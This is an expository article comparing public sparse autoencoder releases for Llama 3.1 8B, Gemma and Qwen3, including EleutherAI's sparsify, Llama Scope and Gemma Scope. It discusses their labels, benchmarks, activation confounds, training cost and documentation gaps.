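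Labels are the weakest part of Goodfire's release. Users could get them only through the company's software, and Goodfire announced in February 2026 that it had deprecated its SAE demo and API, so the labels may no longer be available. The company also removed what it calls toxic features from the 8B SAE, and safety researchers have to request them. Users can download EleutherAI's published explanations for Llama 3.1 8B, so access to them doesn't depend on a company's service.

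Neuronpedia's *Llama3.1-8B* page lists Llama Scope and EleutherAI's dictionaries side by side, but their labels aren't a fair way to compare them. The page shows one Llama Scope latent with the explanation "comparisons between different platforms or products", written by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. EleutherAI's own explanations mostly come from Llama 3.1 70B, with a different prompt.

### The missing head-to-head test

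Paulo and colleagues' explanation scores are the closest thing to a comparison of the designs. EleutherAI's SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than Google's for Gemma 2 9B, but the test, which EleutherAI ran itself, can't isolate the effect of the design because the language models, widths and training text also differed.

Independent benchmarks mostly cover dictionaries other than EleutherAI's. *SAEBench* includes eight kinds of measurement and over 200 SAEs, which its researchers trained themselves so they could vary one setting at a time. *CE-Bench* (2025) uses 93 public SAEs from the SAEBench and SAE-Lens collections. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the layers, positions and widths of Llama Scope, both Gemma suites and Qwen Scope, but leaves EleutherAI out of the comparison.

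In November 2026, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reported results for 44 released SAEs, including some from Llama Scope and both Gemma suites. At the three Llama 3.1 8B layers the paper lists, Llama Scope's SAEs left 32–42% of the variance unexplained on Wikipedia text. The narrower SAEs left 5 to 7 percentage points more unexplained than the wider ones.

That study also points to a problem a fair test must avoid. Language models have enormous activations on a few tokens, often the first in a passage. These can make up much of the total variance, so a dictionary that reconstructs them well may look accurate even if it does badly on ordinary tokens. Llama Scope and the Gemma suites leave out start, end and padding tokens in training. The sparsify documentation doesn't mention excluding them, so a test should measure ordinary tokens separately.

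EleutherAI's 32x set and Llama Scope both have SAEs with 131,072 latents for the MLPs of layers 23 and 29 in Llama 3.1 8B, which would allow a good test. A researcher could run both on the same new text, at several matching levels of sparsity, and compare reconstruction error, loss increase and explanation scores. Pythia 160M is another candidate, because SAEBench has its own SAEs for it.

Even this test would not show why one set did better, because the sets differ in training text, recipe, and perhaps number of tokens. Nobody seems to have tested whether those choices make EleutherAI's Llama and Pythia dictionaries better or worse than the alternatives. The effect of training on chats is also untested for these models, apart from Goodfire's informal comparison.

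### Broad suites and reusable code

Lieberum and colleagues argue that circuit analysis needs a comprehensive suite of sparse autoencoders, because a circuit can run through any layer. Most groups outside large companies can't afford to train one. Their suite, Gemma Scope, took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3, and its stored activations filled about 20 million gigabytes. By a rough estimate, EleutherAI's four 64x dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B needed about 1% as much computation as Gemma Scope, including running the language model. With a public suite, other groups don't have to train their own, and studies that use the same dictionaries are easier to compare.

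A uniform suite also repeats its flaws in every dictionary. Every study of Gemma Scope that matches latents between dictionaries has to deal with the shared seed. Each suite is also made for one family of language models, so users needed a new one when Gemma 3 came out. They can't count on getting new suites in the future, either. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team writes that it has made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

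EleutherAI's reusable training code, sparsify, is most useful when no released suite fits a researcher's question. It let He and colleagues train their own SAEs to study Qwen3 in January 2026. A researcher who needs only one layer can train an SAE for that layer on suitable text, which takes far less computation than training a full suite. Because EleutherAI's training data is public, other researchers can also repeat the training and measure how much a result depends on the random seed.

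The Qwen3 releases show why both full coverage and public training data are useful. Qwen Scope covers every layer, but only the residual stream, and its training text is private. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features* therefore introduced another set for the chat versions of Qwen3, trained on public web text. That set includes attention and MLP dictionaries for the two smaller models, but for the 8-billion-parameter model it covers only the residual stream of layers 0 to 8. Public data makes the set easier to reproduce, but doesn't make full coverage less expensive.

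Small releases need better documentation than suites, because users can't assume that every dictionary has the same settings. EleutherAI could supply much of the missing documentation without training anything new, by listing each dictionary's hookpoint, k, seed, number of training tokens and loss increase. For now, Llama Scope is the better starting point for comparing layers of Llama 3.1 8B, while sparsify is more useful for studying a model or a kind of text that no suite covers.
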